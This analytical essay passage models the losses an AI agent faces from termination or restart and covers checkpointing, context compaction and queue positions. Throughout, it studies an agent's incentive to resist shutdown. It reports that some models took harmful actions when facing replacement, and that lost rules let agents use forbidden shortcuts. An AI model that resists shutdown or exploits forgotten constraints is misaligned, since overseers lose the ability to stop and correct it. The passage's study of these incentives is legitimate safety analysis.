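For a valuable job, the baseline stake can be far larger than the progress at risk. If the client paid 1,000 for the same ten hours, termination would cost 960 at the start and 996 after nine hours. Anyone worried that the agent would resist being switched off after nine hours should therefore have been almost as worried at the start.

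### Why the loss looks like the bill

The restart loss at hour 9 is 36, and the agent has spent 36. The two figures also match at every earlier hour, so on this job both readings predict that resistance to a restart would grow with the hours worked.

The figures match because, in the example, redoing the work costs the same as doing it the first time. Every hour was useful, the agent did all the work itself, and the price hasn't changed. If any of these conditions were different, the figures would no longer match.

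Suppose the agent spends nine hours on dead ends that teach it nothing. It has spent 36 but still has ten hours of work ahead, as it did at the start, so a restart would cost it nothing. Termination would cost 60, all of it baseline stake. If the dead ends did teach the agent something, a restart that erased this knowledge would cost the effort of rediscovering it.

Now suppose a colleague gives the agent nine hours of finished work. The agent has spent nothing, but a restart would cost it 36, because it would have to do that work itself.

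Redoing work can also take less time than doing it the first time. An agent that has kept good notes, or that knows which of its attempts worked, might redo each hour's work in fifteen minutes. At 4 an hour, that is 1 for each original hour, so the restart loss at hour 9 is 9, a quarter of the 36 the agent has spent.

Redoing lost work can also take more than the original work did, because the agent may be interrupted again while it catches up. Suppose each hour of work carries a 10 per cent chance of a crash that destroys all progress. An agent starting from nothing then needs 15.8 hours of work on average to get back to hour 9, because some attempts will fail. The restart loss is therefore about 63, although an agent that reached hour 9 on its first attempt has spent only 36.

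This effect becomes severe for long tasks. Asmussen and colleagues prove that if task length has no upper limit, the total time under restart always has a heavy tail, meaning the chance of an extremely long total shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. This happens because the same task has to fit between two failures, and a task that is too long for one gap is probably too long for the next. Sodre shows that the average total time is infinite when task lengths and times between failures both follow exponential distributions and the average time to a failure is no longer than the average task.

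A sensible agent would give up after a restart if redoing the work cost more than V(s), the value of its prospects before the restart. The restart loss is therefore the lower of V(s) and the cost of redoing the work. In the running example, V(s) is 96 at hour 9, so if redoing the nine hours cost 200, the agent would abandon the job and lose 96.

Accountants use the same rule to measure an asset's deprival value. In IPSASB's *Conceptual Framework for General Purpose Financial Reporting by Public Sector Entities*, a consultation paper from a board that sets accounting standards for public bodies, deprival value is the answer to the question, "What loss would the entity sustain if deprived of the asset?" The loss can't exceed the cost of replacing the asset, because an owner would replace an asset worth having. If the asset isn't worth replacing, the loss is whatever the owner could still have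 got by using or selling it. In either case, the loss doesn't depend on what the owner originally paid.

Nine finished hours of work are an asset in this sense. Replacing them would cost 36, and they give the agent prospects worth 96, so their deprival value is 36. Their original cost was also 36, but only because prices hadn't changed and the agent had wasted no time.

### When the payment arrives

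The loss from termination has grown from 60 to 96 because the client pays at the end. Each hour of work reduces the remaining cost of getting the 100, but the whole 100 stays at risk until the job is finished. The loss changes differently if the client pays at other times. In each of the following cases, the work costs 4 an hour and the job is worth 60 at the start.

| How the client pays | Termination loss at the start | After 5 hours | After 9 hours |
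|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on completion | 60 | 80 | 96 |
| 50 after the fifth hour, 50 on completion | 60 | 30 | 46 |
| 10 for each hour as the agent works it | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| 10 an hour on a steady job with no fixed end | 60 | 60 | 60 |

When the client pays 10 for each hour, the agent makes a profit of 6 an hour. After nine hours, it has only one more hour's profit to lose. It has done as much work as the agent waiting for 100, but it has already made 54 that it will keep even if it is interrupted.

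With two instalments, the loss rises to 80 just before the first payment, drops to 30 once it arrives, and then rises again. An agent that wanted to avoid losses would have the most reason to object to termination shortly before each payment.

The steady job might be watching a server for faults. Suppose there is always a 10 per cent chance that the coming hour will be the last, because the client may no longer need the service. The agent can then always expect ten more hours of work at a profit of 6 an hour, so termination would lose it an expected profit of 60, whether it came on the first day or after a year. After a year the agent has done a great deal of work, but none of it has brought the agent closer to finishing anything.

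The timing of payment also affects the loss from a restart. Suppose the client pays by the hour but won't pay twice for the same hour. After w hours, redoing the work costs 4w, and the profit left to earn is 60 − 6w. The restart loss is the lower of the two. It rises to 24 at hour 6, then falls to 6 at hour 9, when the agent would rather give up the last hour's profit than repeat nine hours without pay.

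How much an agent loses when it is interrupted depends on when the benefits of its work become safe from interruption. A benefit here is anything that counts towards the agent's objective. In METR's example, an agent that answers a thousand separate mathematics problems can deliver each answer as it goes, so stopping it halfway loses only the answers it hasn't given yet. An agent that is debugging a complex system may have nothing to deliver until it has removed the last fault.

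Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, similarly distinguish two types of project. In most research and development, nobody benefits until every stage is complete, but in other projects the stages are optional. For example, a company testing a new product on consumers could launch it without further tests. If an interruption ended the testing but left the company free to launch, the company would lose only what it might have learned from the remaining tests. That loss falls to zero by the time the last result is in, however much the company has spent on testing.

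An agent's work can also increase the loss from an interruption by creating a risk of harm, which isn't progress in the ordinary sense. Suppose the ten-hour job is to move a company's records to a new database, and the old database is out of use between the third hour and the seventh. If termination during those hours leaves the company without either database, and V(s′) is therefore −30, the loss at hour 5 is 110. By hour 9 the new database is running, only some tidying up remains before the client pays, and the loss is down to 96. The extra 30 is part of the progress at risk because earlier work created it, but it applies only in the middle of the job.

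### Finishing what nobody would start

Suppose the client cuts the fee from 100 to 30 after nine hours. A job that costs 40 isn't worth starting for 30, but the agent should still spend the last 4 to finish it and collect the fee.

The baseline stake is now zero, because an agent that hadn't begun would lose nothing if the client withdrew the job. Termination at hour 9 would lose the agent 26, all of it progress at risk. A restart would also mean a loss of 26, since the agent wouldn't do the work again for 30. The popular claim is closest to the truth in this case, because an agent near the end would lose something substantial purely because of the work it has done. Even so, the loss of 26 is less than the 36 it has already put in.

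Roberts and Weitzman work out when to continue a staged project whose benefit is uncertain. The decision-maker pays for each stage in turn, can stop at any point, and receives the benefit only after the last stage. If the benefit were certain, the decision-maker would only need to compare it with the remaining cost. When it is uncertain, the decision-maker also learns more about its size at each stage. Because they can stop after bad news, it is sometimes worth continuing even when the expected benefit is lower than the remaining cost.

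In their rule, C is the expected cost of finishing, μ is the expected benefit if the project goes all the way, and σ is the standard deviation of the benefit, a measure of how uncertain it is. The decision-maker should continue if:

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

Y is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is the average of all draws that are at least μ. The inequality includes the remaining cost and the prospective benefit, but not the money already spent. Roberts and Weitzman note that past spending can still matter if being poorer changes the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

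Suppose σ always equals C, so that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The rule is then to continue as long as the expected benefit is at least 30 per cent of the remaining cost. At the start of a project that costs 40, the expected benefit has to be at least 12. When only 4 remains to be spent, anything above about 1.2 is enough. A project with an expected benefit of 5 is therefore not worth starting, but it is well worth finishing once only 4 remains to be spent.

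A project can become harder to justify as it proceeds, because the value of further news falls along with the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of an oil company that pays for a cheap seismic test at a site where it expects to lose money, since the test might reveal a rich field and the company can walk away if it doesn't. Suppose σ is always twice C. With 40 still to spend, the decision-maker should continue even if the expected benefit is as low as −41. With 4 left to spend, the limit is about −4. A project with an expected benefit of −20 is therefore worth starting because the estimate might improve, but if it hasn't improved by the last stage, the decision-maker should stop, because the remaining chance of good news is too small to justify the cost.

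Roberts and Weitzman assume that a decision-maker learns nothing about a project's remaining cost by spending money on it. Pindyck (1993) drops this assumption in *Investments of uncertain cost* and considers two kinds of uncertainty about the remaining cost, using the construction of nuclear power plants in the 1980s as an example. One is technical uncertainty about how much time, effort and material the project will need, which the builder can resolve only by building. The other is uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not anyone is building.

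An agent halfway through the ten-hour job may discover that it has ten hours left instead of five. Its continuation value is then 60, the same as at the start, so it would lose no more from termination than it would have at hour 0. But the job now needs fifteen hours in all, so an agent that had to start again would have a continuation value of only 40. A restart would therefore lose the agent the 20 it gained from the first five hours of work, even though the total at stake hasn't grown.

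The restart loss changes with the price of work. Suppose the agent has spent 20 by the halfway point, after five hours at 4 an hour. If the hourly price then doubles to 8, redoing those five hours would cost 40. If it falls to 2, redoing them would cost 10.

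## How much of the loss can saving the work remove?

In the ten-hour job, a checkpoint at hour 8 reduces the loss if the agent crashes at hour 9 from 36 to 4. Over a whole job, the benefit of saving depends on how often interruptions happen and how often the agent saves.

### Working without saves

Suppose interruptions arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and each one sends the agent back to the beginning. How long does the agent take to finish a job that needs L unbroken hours of work?

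The chance of getting through L hours without an interruption is e^(−λL), so the agent needs e^(λL) attempts on average. Every attempt except the last ends in an interruption, which makes e^(λL) − 1 interruptions on average. Interruptions come 1/λ hours apart on average, so:

expected time = (e^(λL) − 1) / λ

With one interruption every ten hours on average, λ is 0.1 per hour. A ten-hour job then needs about 2.7 attempts on average, of which about 1.7 are interrupted. At one interruption every ten hours, the job takes about 17 hours. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) derives a more general formula for large computing jobs, which includes the time a system takes to save, notice a failure and recover. If those times are all zero, the formula reduces to this one.

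| Hours of work needed | Expected hours without saves | Expected hours with free hourly saves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 10.5 |
| 27 | 139 | 28 |
| 50 | 1,474 | 53 |

Without saves, the 50-hour job takes almost thirty times as long as it would with no interruptions, because the agent must work for 50 hours in a row when interruptions come every ten hours on average. If the agent saves every hour, it needs only one uninterrupted hour at a time, and each of the 50 hours of work takes about 1.05 hours on average.

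Interruptions also lower the ten-hour job's value at the start from 60 to 31, because the job pays 100 and 17 hours of work at 4 an hour cost about 69. Free hourly saves bring the value back up to 58.

### How often to save

Saves usually take some time. Let C be the time one save takes and μ the average time between interruptions, which is 1/λ. An agent that saves every T hours spends a fraction C/T of its time on saving. Each interruption destroys, on average, the work of half an interval, so redoing lost work takes up a further T/(2μ). More frequent saves increase the first fraction and reduce the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives a formula known as Young's rule:

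T = √(2Cμ)

If a save takes three minutes (0.05 hours) and interruptions come every ten hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.05 × 10), or one hour. The agent then spends about 5 per cent of its time saving and another 5 per cent redoing lost work, so the 50-hour job takes about 55 hours.

The agent doesn't have to get the interval exactly right. Saving every half hour or every two hours would bring the total to about 57 hours. Larger errors add more time. The job would take about 81 hours with a save every five minutes, and about 87 with a save every ten hours. Because of the square root, the best interval would only double if interruptions became four times rarer.

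Young's rule is an approximation, and Aupy and colleagues note that it works only when a save is short compared with the time between interruptions. They also prove that when interruptions arrive at a constant rate, the best plan divides the work into equal stretches. Equal stretches are harder to achieve for an agent that saves whenever it completes something, because some steps take much longer than others. Suppose saving takes no time and an agent divides the 50-hour job into five stretches. If each stretch is ten hours long, the job takes 86 hours on average. If one stretch is 30 hours long and the other four are five hours each, it takes 217 hours on average. In an extreme case, a single stretch between checkpoints can have the infinite average completion time that Sodre found for restarts.

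### The risk since the last save

The restart formula also gives the progress at risk at any moment. If u hours have passed since the last save, an interruption costs the agent the time it needs to get those u hours back, which is (e^(λu) − 1)/λ, at 4 an hour. The table applies this to the ten-hour job with an interruption every ten hours on average. (The figures are a little lower than in the earlier crash example, since an interruption can now come partway through an hour.)

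| Useful hours done | Progress at risk without saves | Progress at risk with free hourly saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 29 | 2 |
| 5.9 | 32 | 4 |
| 6, just after saving | 33 | 0 |
| 9.5 | 63 | 2 |

Without saves, the progress at risk keeps growing, and it grows faster than the agent's spending. With hourly saves, it climbs between saves and drops to zero at each one. An agent half an hour into the job therefore has as much to lose from a restart as one that has worked for nine and a half hours, although the second has spent nineteen times as much. On a 50-hour job, the progress at risk at hour 49.5 would still be 2.

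If an agent saves regularly, the progress reading predicts that any reluctance to be restarted will depend on how long ago it last saved, not on how many hours it has worked in total.

The table doesn't cover termination. If the client cancels the job just after the ninth hourly save, the agent loses almost the whole payment, and the saved files don't reduce that loss.

### How current agents save their work

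The simplest way to save work is to write it down in ordinary files. A long task often doesn't fit into a language model's context, so the agent must work in separate sessions. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explain that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Their solution, from November 2025, starts with an agent that sets up the project for later sessions. According to AI Engineer, it turns a request such as "build a browser" into a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a repository under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Flags record which features pass their tests.

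A new session can read these files and take up the next unfinished feature. It gets back the code and whatever the previous session wrote down, but not what that session learned and left out, and agents can easily leave out their failures. Anthropic calls failed approaches the most important part of the log, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. One sample entry names a numerical method that didn't work, explains why and gives the method that replaced it.

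Anthropic also advises that an agent working on its own should "commit and push" after every meaningful unit of work. Committing records a version of the files, and pushing copies it to another machine, so the work survives if the first machine fails. *Workrs* (Droob, Morratz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with the same precaution for running ordinary computing jobs on small devices. The system freezes a running job, saves its state as a set of files and sends them to a coordinating computer, which can resume the job on another device. The snapshot includes the running program's memory, which version control doesn't save.

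A save can also preserve a mistake. Aupy and colleagues study errors that go unnoticed at first, so the latest checkpoint may already contain wrong data. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in hour 3 and discovers it in hour 9. The save from hour 8 contains the error. If the agent has kept every version, it can return to the save from hour 2 and redo six or seven hours of work, but if it has been overwriting a single file, it may have to start again. Aupy and colleagues propose checking the work immediately before saving it. A coding agent can do something similar by running its tests before each commit.

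A session log records the steps that led to the current state of the work, which the files alone do not show. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes how the company first ran the model's scaffold, the log and the agent's working files in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. The new design stores the log outside both the scaffold and the container. If the scaffold crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last recorded event. If the container fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new container, which the system sets up from a standard recipe. Any edits that existed only in the old container would still be lost.

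The log also keeps material that no longer fits in the model's context. Anthropic points out that when a scaffold summarises older material, it's difficult to know in advance which details a later step will need. With the full log in storage, the agent can go back and read them. But Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested four models on two sets of programming tasks and found that they rarely retrieved removed material when they could, and that being able to retrieve it didn't make them more accurate.

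In *Making every harness durable*, an October 2026 post, the cloud-hosting company Vercel introduces its own tool for resuming agents interrupted in the middle of a step. In its example, a coding agent writes a new page for an app, submits it and is waiting for automatic checks to finish when the process running it times out. A rented server with permanent storage would still have the files, but it wouldn't automatically record which model and tool calls had finished, so a restarted agent might repeat them. Vercel's tool logs the result of each completed call so that a new process can read the results and continue from there.

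A log of completed calls doesn't show what happened to a call that was under way when the process stopped. If the agent was reading a file, it can read it again. If it was sending a payment, the payment may or may not have gone through, and trying again could send it twice. The agent has to check with the bank before it continues, even if it saved all its own work.

Some agents have almost no unsaved work most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that seem to run continuously but are mostly asleep. An event such as an incoming message or a timer wakes the agent, which works briefly, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. New events go into a permanent list so that a crash doesn't lose them. An agent like this could run for a year and have no more progress at risk between two events than it had in its first week. If it crashed during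 a run, it would lose at most that run's work.

Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of this pattern in an evening with a short script and a single data file. In Osmani's view, most of what the large companies have added makes the pattern recoverable, secure and easy to monitor at scale.

### A cheaper option than resisting

An agent that expects an interruption can therefore protect most of its progress without trying to prevent the interruption. In the ten-hour job, a three-minute save means a loss of 0.2. If the agent has one unsaved hour, it would lose about 4 in a restart, so it should save if it thinks the chance of a restart in the next few moments is more than 5 per cent. With nine unsaved hours, a chance of just over half a per cent is enough.

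The more unsaved work an agent has, the more reason it has to respond to a possible interruption. But saving is usually the response that takes the least effort. It also protects the work whether or not the interruption comes, while an attempt to prevent the interruption may fail and leave the work unprotected. Once the agent has saved, a restart no longer threatens the work, so the agent would need some other reason to resist.

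If a user is about to stop an agent immediately, the agent may need to ask for three more minutes to save its work. This request is a mild form of resistance, but most users would probably want to hear it. The user can avoid the problem by giving notice or by stopping the agent just after a scheduled save. An agent that saves every hour has little reason to ask, since it can lose at most an hour's work.

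Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, which some people call "context anxiety". It hurried to wrap up when it could have left good notes for the next session. Anthropic changed the scaffold to give the model a fresh context at intervals. When it tried the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour had disappeared. This is a developer's account of two models, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an agent can handle an expected interruption badly without resisting it.

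### When nobody takes the work up again

Saving only helps if someone later resumes the work. Let q be the chance that the agent, or another worker at no extra cost, resumes the job after an interruption at hour 9. We ignore any further interruptions to keep the calculation simple. If the agent has just saved, the interruption reduces its continuation value from 96 to 96q, a loss of 96 × (1 − q). If it hasn't saved anything, the job would have to restart from the beginning, where the continuation value is 60, so the loss is 96 − 60q.

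| Chance that the job resumes | Loss with no save | Loss just after a save |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 0 |
| 90% | 42 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 66 | 48 |
| 0% | 96 | 96 |

At 90 per cent, saving removes more than three quarters of the loss. At 50 per cent it removes about a quarter, and if nobody will resume the job it removes nothing. Most of the loss that remains after a save is baseline stake. Of the 9.6 in the second row, 6 would have been at risk before the agent had done any work, and the other 3.6 is progress at risk.

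The agent's choices depend on its estimate of q, which may be wrong. If a user intends to restart the job tomorrow but the agent thinks there is only an even chance of that, it has as much reason to avoid the interruption as if the user were going to toss a coin to decide whether to cancel. Saving more often won't raise the agent's estimate, but evidence that work usually resumes would, and so would a system that resumes it automatically. In Droob and colleagues' design, each device regularly signals that it's still running, and backup coordinators can take over if the main one fails, so resuming a job doesn't depend on a person remembering it.

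An agent that is certain to be resumed can still be resumed late. In Aupy and colleagues' general formula, the time a system stands idle after each failure adds to the total however often it saves. If a crashed agent waits five hours on average before anyone notices, the 50-hour job with hourly three-minute saves takes about 83 hours instead of 55. Saving more often would hardly shorten the wait, and the wait doesn't change the best interval between saves.

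These figures also depend on the saved copy containing everything the next worker needs. A file may not include the agent's context, and saving it doesn't preserve the agent's place in a queue.

### Saving the agent is not saving the work

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) might sound like protection against the loss from an interruption. In it, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds to any given text.

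One of its reasons was safety, because in tests some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement by a newer version and had no other way to object. The company also cited users' attachment to particular models, research on older models and, most speculatively, the models' welfare. It promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them.

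The commitment still stood in late November 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its documentation page on the status of each model, repeats it and adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. For now, preserving a model doesn't mean people can use it. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 retired in the summer of 2026, and developers' requests to either return an error. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers could still use it after it retired in January 2026, and developers could apply for access. The company didn't promise to do the same for every model.

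Saving the weights preserves none of the progress on a task, because ordinary use doesn't change them. They are the same after nine hours of the ten-hour job as they were before it began. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by thezvi, a newsletter on AI, calls current models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers". All of the agent's progress is in its files, its context and its effects on the outside world. An interruption at hour 9 that left only the weights would be an ordinary restart, with the same loss of 36.

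If someone instead deleted the weights but kept the files and a good log, a different model could finish the last hour after a briefing that costs 3. An agent that wanted only to get the job done should therefore care far more about backing up its files than about backing up its weights. Preserved weights would matter to an agent that also wanted to keep existing or to finish the job itself, but they would not restore the nine hours of work lost with the files.

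*Model Weight Preservation is not enough* argues for keeping conversations as well as model weights, out of concern that AI systems may be conscious. It questions what preserving the weights would mean for a particular copy of a model in one user's chat folder. Keeping the conversations would preserve some task progress as a side effect, since the conversation an agent has been working in contains much of its context.

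Retirement is also a poor example of an interruption that threatens unfinished work. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that newer ones are much less so. If that aversion gives a model a reason to resist, the reason doesn't depend on how much work it has already put into a job. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is ample time to finish a day-long job. An always-on agent that runs for long enough will outlast its model, but its memory and list of events are stored outside the model, so its owner can connect them to a newer one and the agent can continue from its last save.

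## What is lost when the files are saved but the context or the position is not?

Suppose the agent in the ten-hour job has just saved every file when its session ends at hour 9. The next session will start with a nearly finished program but no record of what the agent tried and abandoned, why it chose one method over another, or what it planned to do next, because that information was only in the agent's context. The agent may also have held a position in the outside world, such as a place in a queue, which saved files can't restore.

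### What the files leave out

A coding agent may read forty files and find that only two matter. It may rule out an obvious repair because it slows the program down, and it may notice an odd test result that it plans to look at later. None of this appears in the finished code. Notes and session logs preserve some of it. Without them, a successor may have to guess the reasons for a choice from the hours spent on it, like the forgetful investor in Baliga and Ely's model.

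Agents also lose context in the normal course of a long task, when the history grows too long and the scaffold replaces it with a summary. Developers call this compaction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped the agent partway through, had one of twelve models compress its history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary and the current state of its files. On average, it then completed 56.7 per cent of the tasks. With Claude Opus 5's summaries, which were the best, it completed 68.5 per cent.

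These figures probably overstate the permanent loss. The agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed, so it had none to spare for recovering what the summary left out. And an agent that has solved a task three times might fail the fourth time, even with its history intact.

The timing of the compaction mattered in opposite ways for different kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

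| Progress when stopped | Search, with a summary | Coding, with a summary | Coding, files only | Coding, back to the original files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53 | 64 | 67 | 49 |
| 50% | 43 | 73 | 58 | 36 |
| 75% | 35 | 86 | 72 | 16 |

In the search tasks, the agent was looking for facts on the web and its findings existed mainly in its context, so the longer it had worked, the more it would lose with that context. In the coding tasks, much of its progress was in the files. Three quarters of the way through, an agent given those files but no history succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for an agent that had to start from the original files with the same few steps left. Adding a summary of the history raised the success rate to 86 per cent, so the history still had some value late in the work. A quarter of the way through, the history had no detectable value.

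When a summary left out something important, the agent was more likely to repeat work it had already done. Other summaries presented a tentative idea as a settled conclusion, which was more common in runs that ended early without success than in runs that used up all their steps. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes how this can happen with a plan. The model writes the plan into the summary, and afterwards the agent can't distinguish it from a fact that its tools established. The paper proposes checking each entry against the tools' output and removing entries that rest only on plans or interpretation.

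On some much longer tasks, compaction does little harm. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents replicated research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small models, with all their work on disk. GPT-5.4 did about as well when its scaffold compacted the history fifteen times or more in a run as when it did so once or twice. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating papers with frequent compaction, compared with about 0.60 without it.

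Rules did disappear from the summaries. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the instructions forbade the agent to copy the original program, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two. Salle and colleagues also examined real coding sessions, where summaries dropped 6 per cent of users' requirements for what to build but 37 per cent of their instructions about what to leave alone.

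If an agent's only objective is to pass the tests, forgetting that it mustn't copy the original doesn't set it back. Its continuation value may even rise, because it can again use a shortcut that the rule had forbidden. The user bears the loss, which may not show up in the test score.

### What it costs to rebuild

Suppose the agent in the running example spent two of its nine hours reading the company's code and three finding that a promising method doesn't work. At 4 an hour, those five hours of learning come to 20. The agent now loses its context but keeps its files.

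With an hour of work left, its successor needs only part of that knowledge. It has to reread only the code for the last step, which takes half an hour and costs 2. If there is also a one in four chance that it will retry the failed method and waste two hours, that adds an expected cost of 2. The total loss is then 4, a fifth of what the knowledge cost. One line in the notes about the failed method would halve that loss.

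If the failed method has no bearing on the last hour, the successor won't try it, so the three hours spent ruling it out don't count towards the loss. The loss from missing context can therefore fall towards the end of a job even as the agent learns more. If the job were instead to research a question and the agent had written nothing down, losing the context at hour 9 would mean starting over, with a loss of 36.

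The takeover experiment by KC and Budathoki suggests that a successor can get most of the benefit of the earlier context from very little text. The full log cut Qwen's median from 99 steps to 41 but added about 80,000 characters to the successor's opening instructions. Summary notes cut the median to 53 and added fewer than 3,000 characters, about a page. The notes had a smaller and less consistent effect on whether the successor solved the task than on how long it took. Qwen solved 46 per cent with the files alone and 51 per cent with the summary, a difference that could be chance, although another model, Devstral, improved from 34 to 44 per cent.

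### When a fresh start helps

Old context can also do harm. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models reasoning problems, each with a failed attempt. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 per cent, even though the models were told to check the attempt first. On a small set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 52 per cent without the failed attempt and 18 per cent with it, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 99 per cent either way. Labelling the attempt as wrong didn't eliminate the drop. In a number puzzle where the structure of solutions could be compared, the models' new answers still resembled the mistaken one.

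Laban and Hayashi (2025) reported a related weakness in earlier models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. The models performed 39 per cent worse on average when a task unfolded over several messages, and they generally didn't recover after a wrong turn. Neither result shows that models stick with an approach because they have already invested work in it. Testing for that requires giving an agent a history of failed attempts and seeing whether it changes its approach.

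An agent might therefore gain from losing its context. Suppose it is stuck at hour 9 and has a 50 per cent chance of completing the job in the last hour. Its continuation value is 50 − 4 = 46. A new instance would need an extra half hour to read the files but would have a 70 per cent chance of finishing, so its continuation value would be 70 − 6 = 64. If the agent can't clear its own context, an interruption that did so would raise the continuation value by 18.

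The evidence on real coding tasks is mixed. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail. A fresh agent then retried the task and could use the stopped agent's edits. With the monitor set to stop runs readily, this raised one model's success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent. When the fresh agent got neither the context nor the edits, the rate was only 66.8 per cent, so the edits were evidently worth keeping. It's harder to say how much the clean context helped, since the fresh agents also received a new budget of steps.

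Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, point out that even when a failure is correctly predicted, a restart helps only if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed with the remaining budget than the current one. In their tests on 19 faults in a mathematics library, restarting reduced one model's success rate by 42 percentage points. Another model's apparent gain of about two points came from a single failed attempt. Discarding the conversation while keeping the files and adding a short summary of their state didn't raise the success rate, and clearing the context doesn't help if the agent's difficulty has another cause.

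### Positions that no checkpoint restores

A new instance can reread saved files, but it may not be able to get back its predecessor's place in a queue. Suppose the agent needs a shared test machine for its last hour of work and has been in the queue for five hours when an interruption sends it to the back. Its loss depends on how long the people who joined after it will need the machine, not on how long it has already waited. If nobody has joined, it loses nothing, but if those people need the machine for eight hours, it loses 8, counting each hour of delay as a loss of 1.

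When an agent is ahead of a rival, a pause may cost it little unless the pause is long enough for the rival to finish first. Suppose the client will pay the 100 to whichever of two agents finishes first, and the rival still needs three hours when our agent needs one. A one-hour pause costs 1, because the agent still wins. A three-hour pause costs the full 96, even if every file survives. With a time-limited offer, a pause likewise makes little difference unless it runs past the deadline. However, if the agent's objective is for the client to get a finished program, it doesn't matter which agent wins.

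Economists call the value that depends on staying in a particular relationship a quasi-rent. It is what an investment earns in its present use beyond what it would earn in its next best use. Klein, Crawford and Alchian made the idea central to the economics of contracts in their 1978 paper *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*.

Suppose two clients each offer 100 for a similar ten-hour job, and the agent can take only one. At the start, it would lose nothing by switching between them. It chooses client A and works for five hours, and spends three of those hours fitting the program to A's systems. Only the other two hours of work would be useful to client B.

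- Staying with A leaves five hours of work, so the continuation value is 100 − 20 = 80.
- Switching to B leaves eight hours of work, so the continuation value is 100 − 32 = 68.

The quasi-rent is 12, which is what the agent would lose if A ended the relationship. The agent has spent 20, but 8 of that went into work it could take elsewhere. The whole 12 is progress at risk, because the agent would have lost nothing by switching at the start.

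Klein, Crawford and Alchian studied how the other party might exploit this. If A knows the agent's position, it can cut the fee to just over 88, and the agent will still do better to stay. Having more to lose can therefore make an agent more willing to give way. The agent would have been wiser to get A to commit to the fee before doing the work that only A could use. Similarly, an agent that breaks off an open negotiation loses only the difference between the deal it expects and the best one it could get from someone else.

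### The cost of getting back in

Returning to a position after leaving it may also take money or effort. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) shows why a firm may sensibly stay in a market that it wouldn't enter today. If conditions might improve and returning is expensive, accepting some losses now can be worthwhile to avoid paying the entry cost again.

Suppose an agent runs a shop on an online marketplace, where opening a shop costs 30. The shop will lose 10 this month. Next month, demand has an even chance of recovering, in which case the shop earns 50. If demand doesn't recover, the agent closes the shop for good.

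| Choice today | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep the shop open | −10 + ½ × 50 = 15 |
| Close, and reopen if demand recovers | ½ × (50 − 30) = 10 |
| Open a new shop today | −30 − 10 + ½ × 50 = −15 |

An agent with a shop should keep it, and an agent without one should wait. If someone forced the first agent to close its shop, the agent would lose 5.

The entry fee that matters is the one the agent would have to pay to reopen the shop in future. The figures would be the same whether it had originally paid 500 for the shop or received it as a gift. An observer might well mistake the agent's persistence for the sunk-cost fallacy, especially since economists call the entry fee a sunk cost. If the marketplace let former owners reopen for free, closing would be worth 25 and the agent should close at once. Closing and staying open are equally good when reopening costs 20.

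*Sunk Costs, Uncertainty and Market Exit* (O'Brien and Folta, 2009) tested the theory on firms' actual decisions and found that uncertainty made firms less likely to leave an industry, but only if the sunk costs of entering and leaving were high enough. An AI agent could face a similar situation if, each time it logged out of a secure system, a person had to review its access again.

### Stopping halfway

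Stopping some operations partway leaves things worse than never starting them. In the earlier database migration example, termination at hour 5 left the company 30 worse off than before the work started. The agent's principals, the people it works for, share this loss and may bear nearly all of it.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause more ordinary damage. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of an agent that someone switches off while it is arranging a meeting for five people, after it has sent two invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. KC and Budathoki stopped a coding agent at 181 points, and at ten of them the code failed tests that it had passed before the agent changed it.

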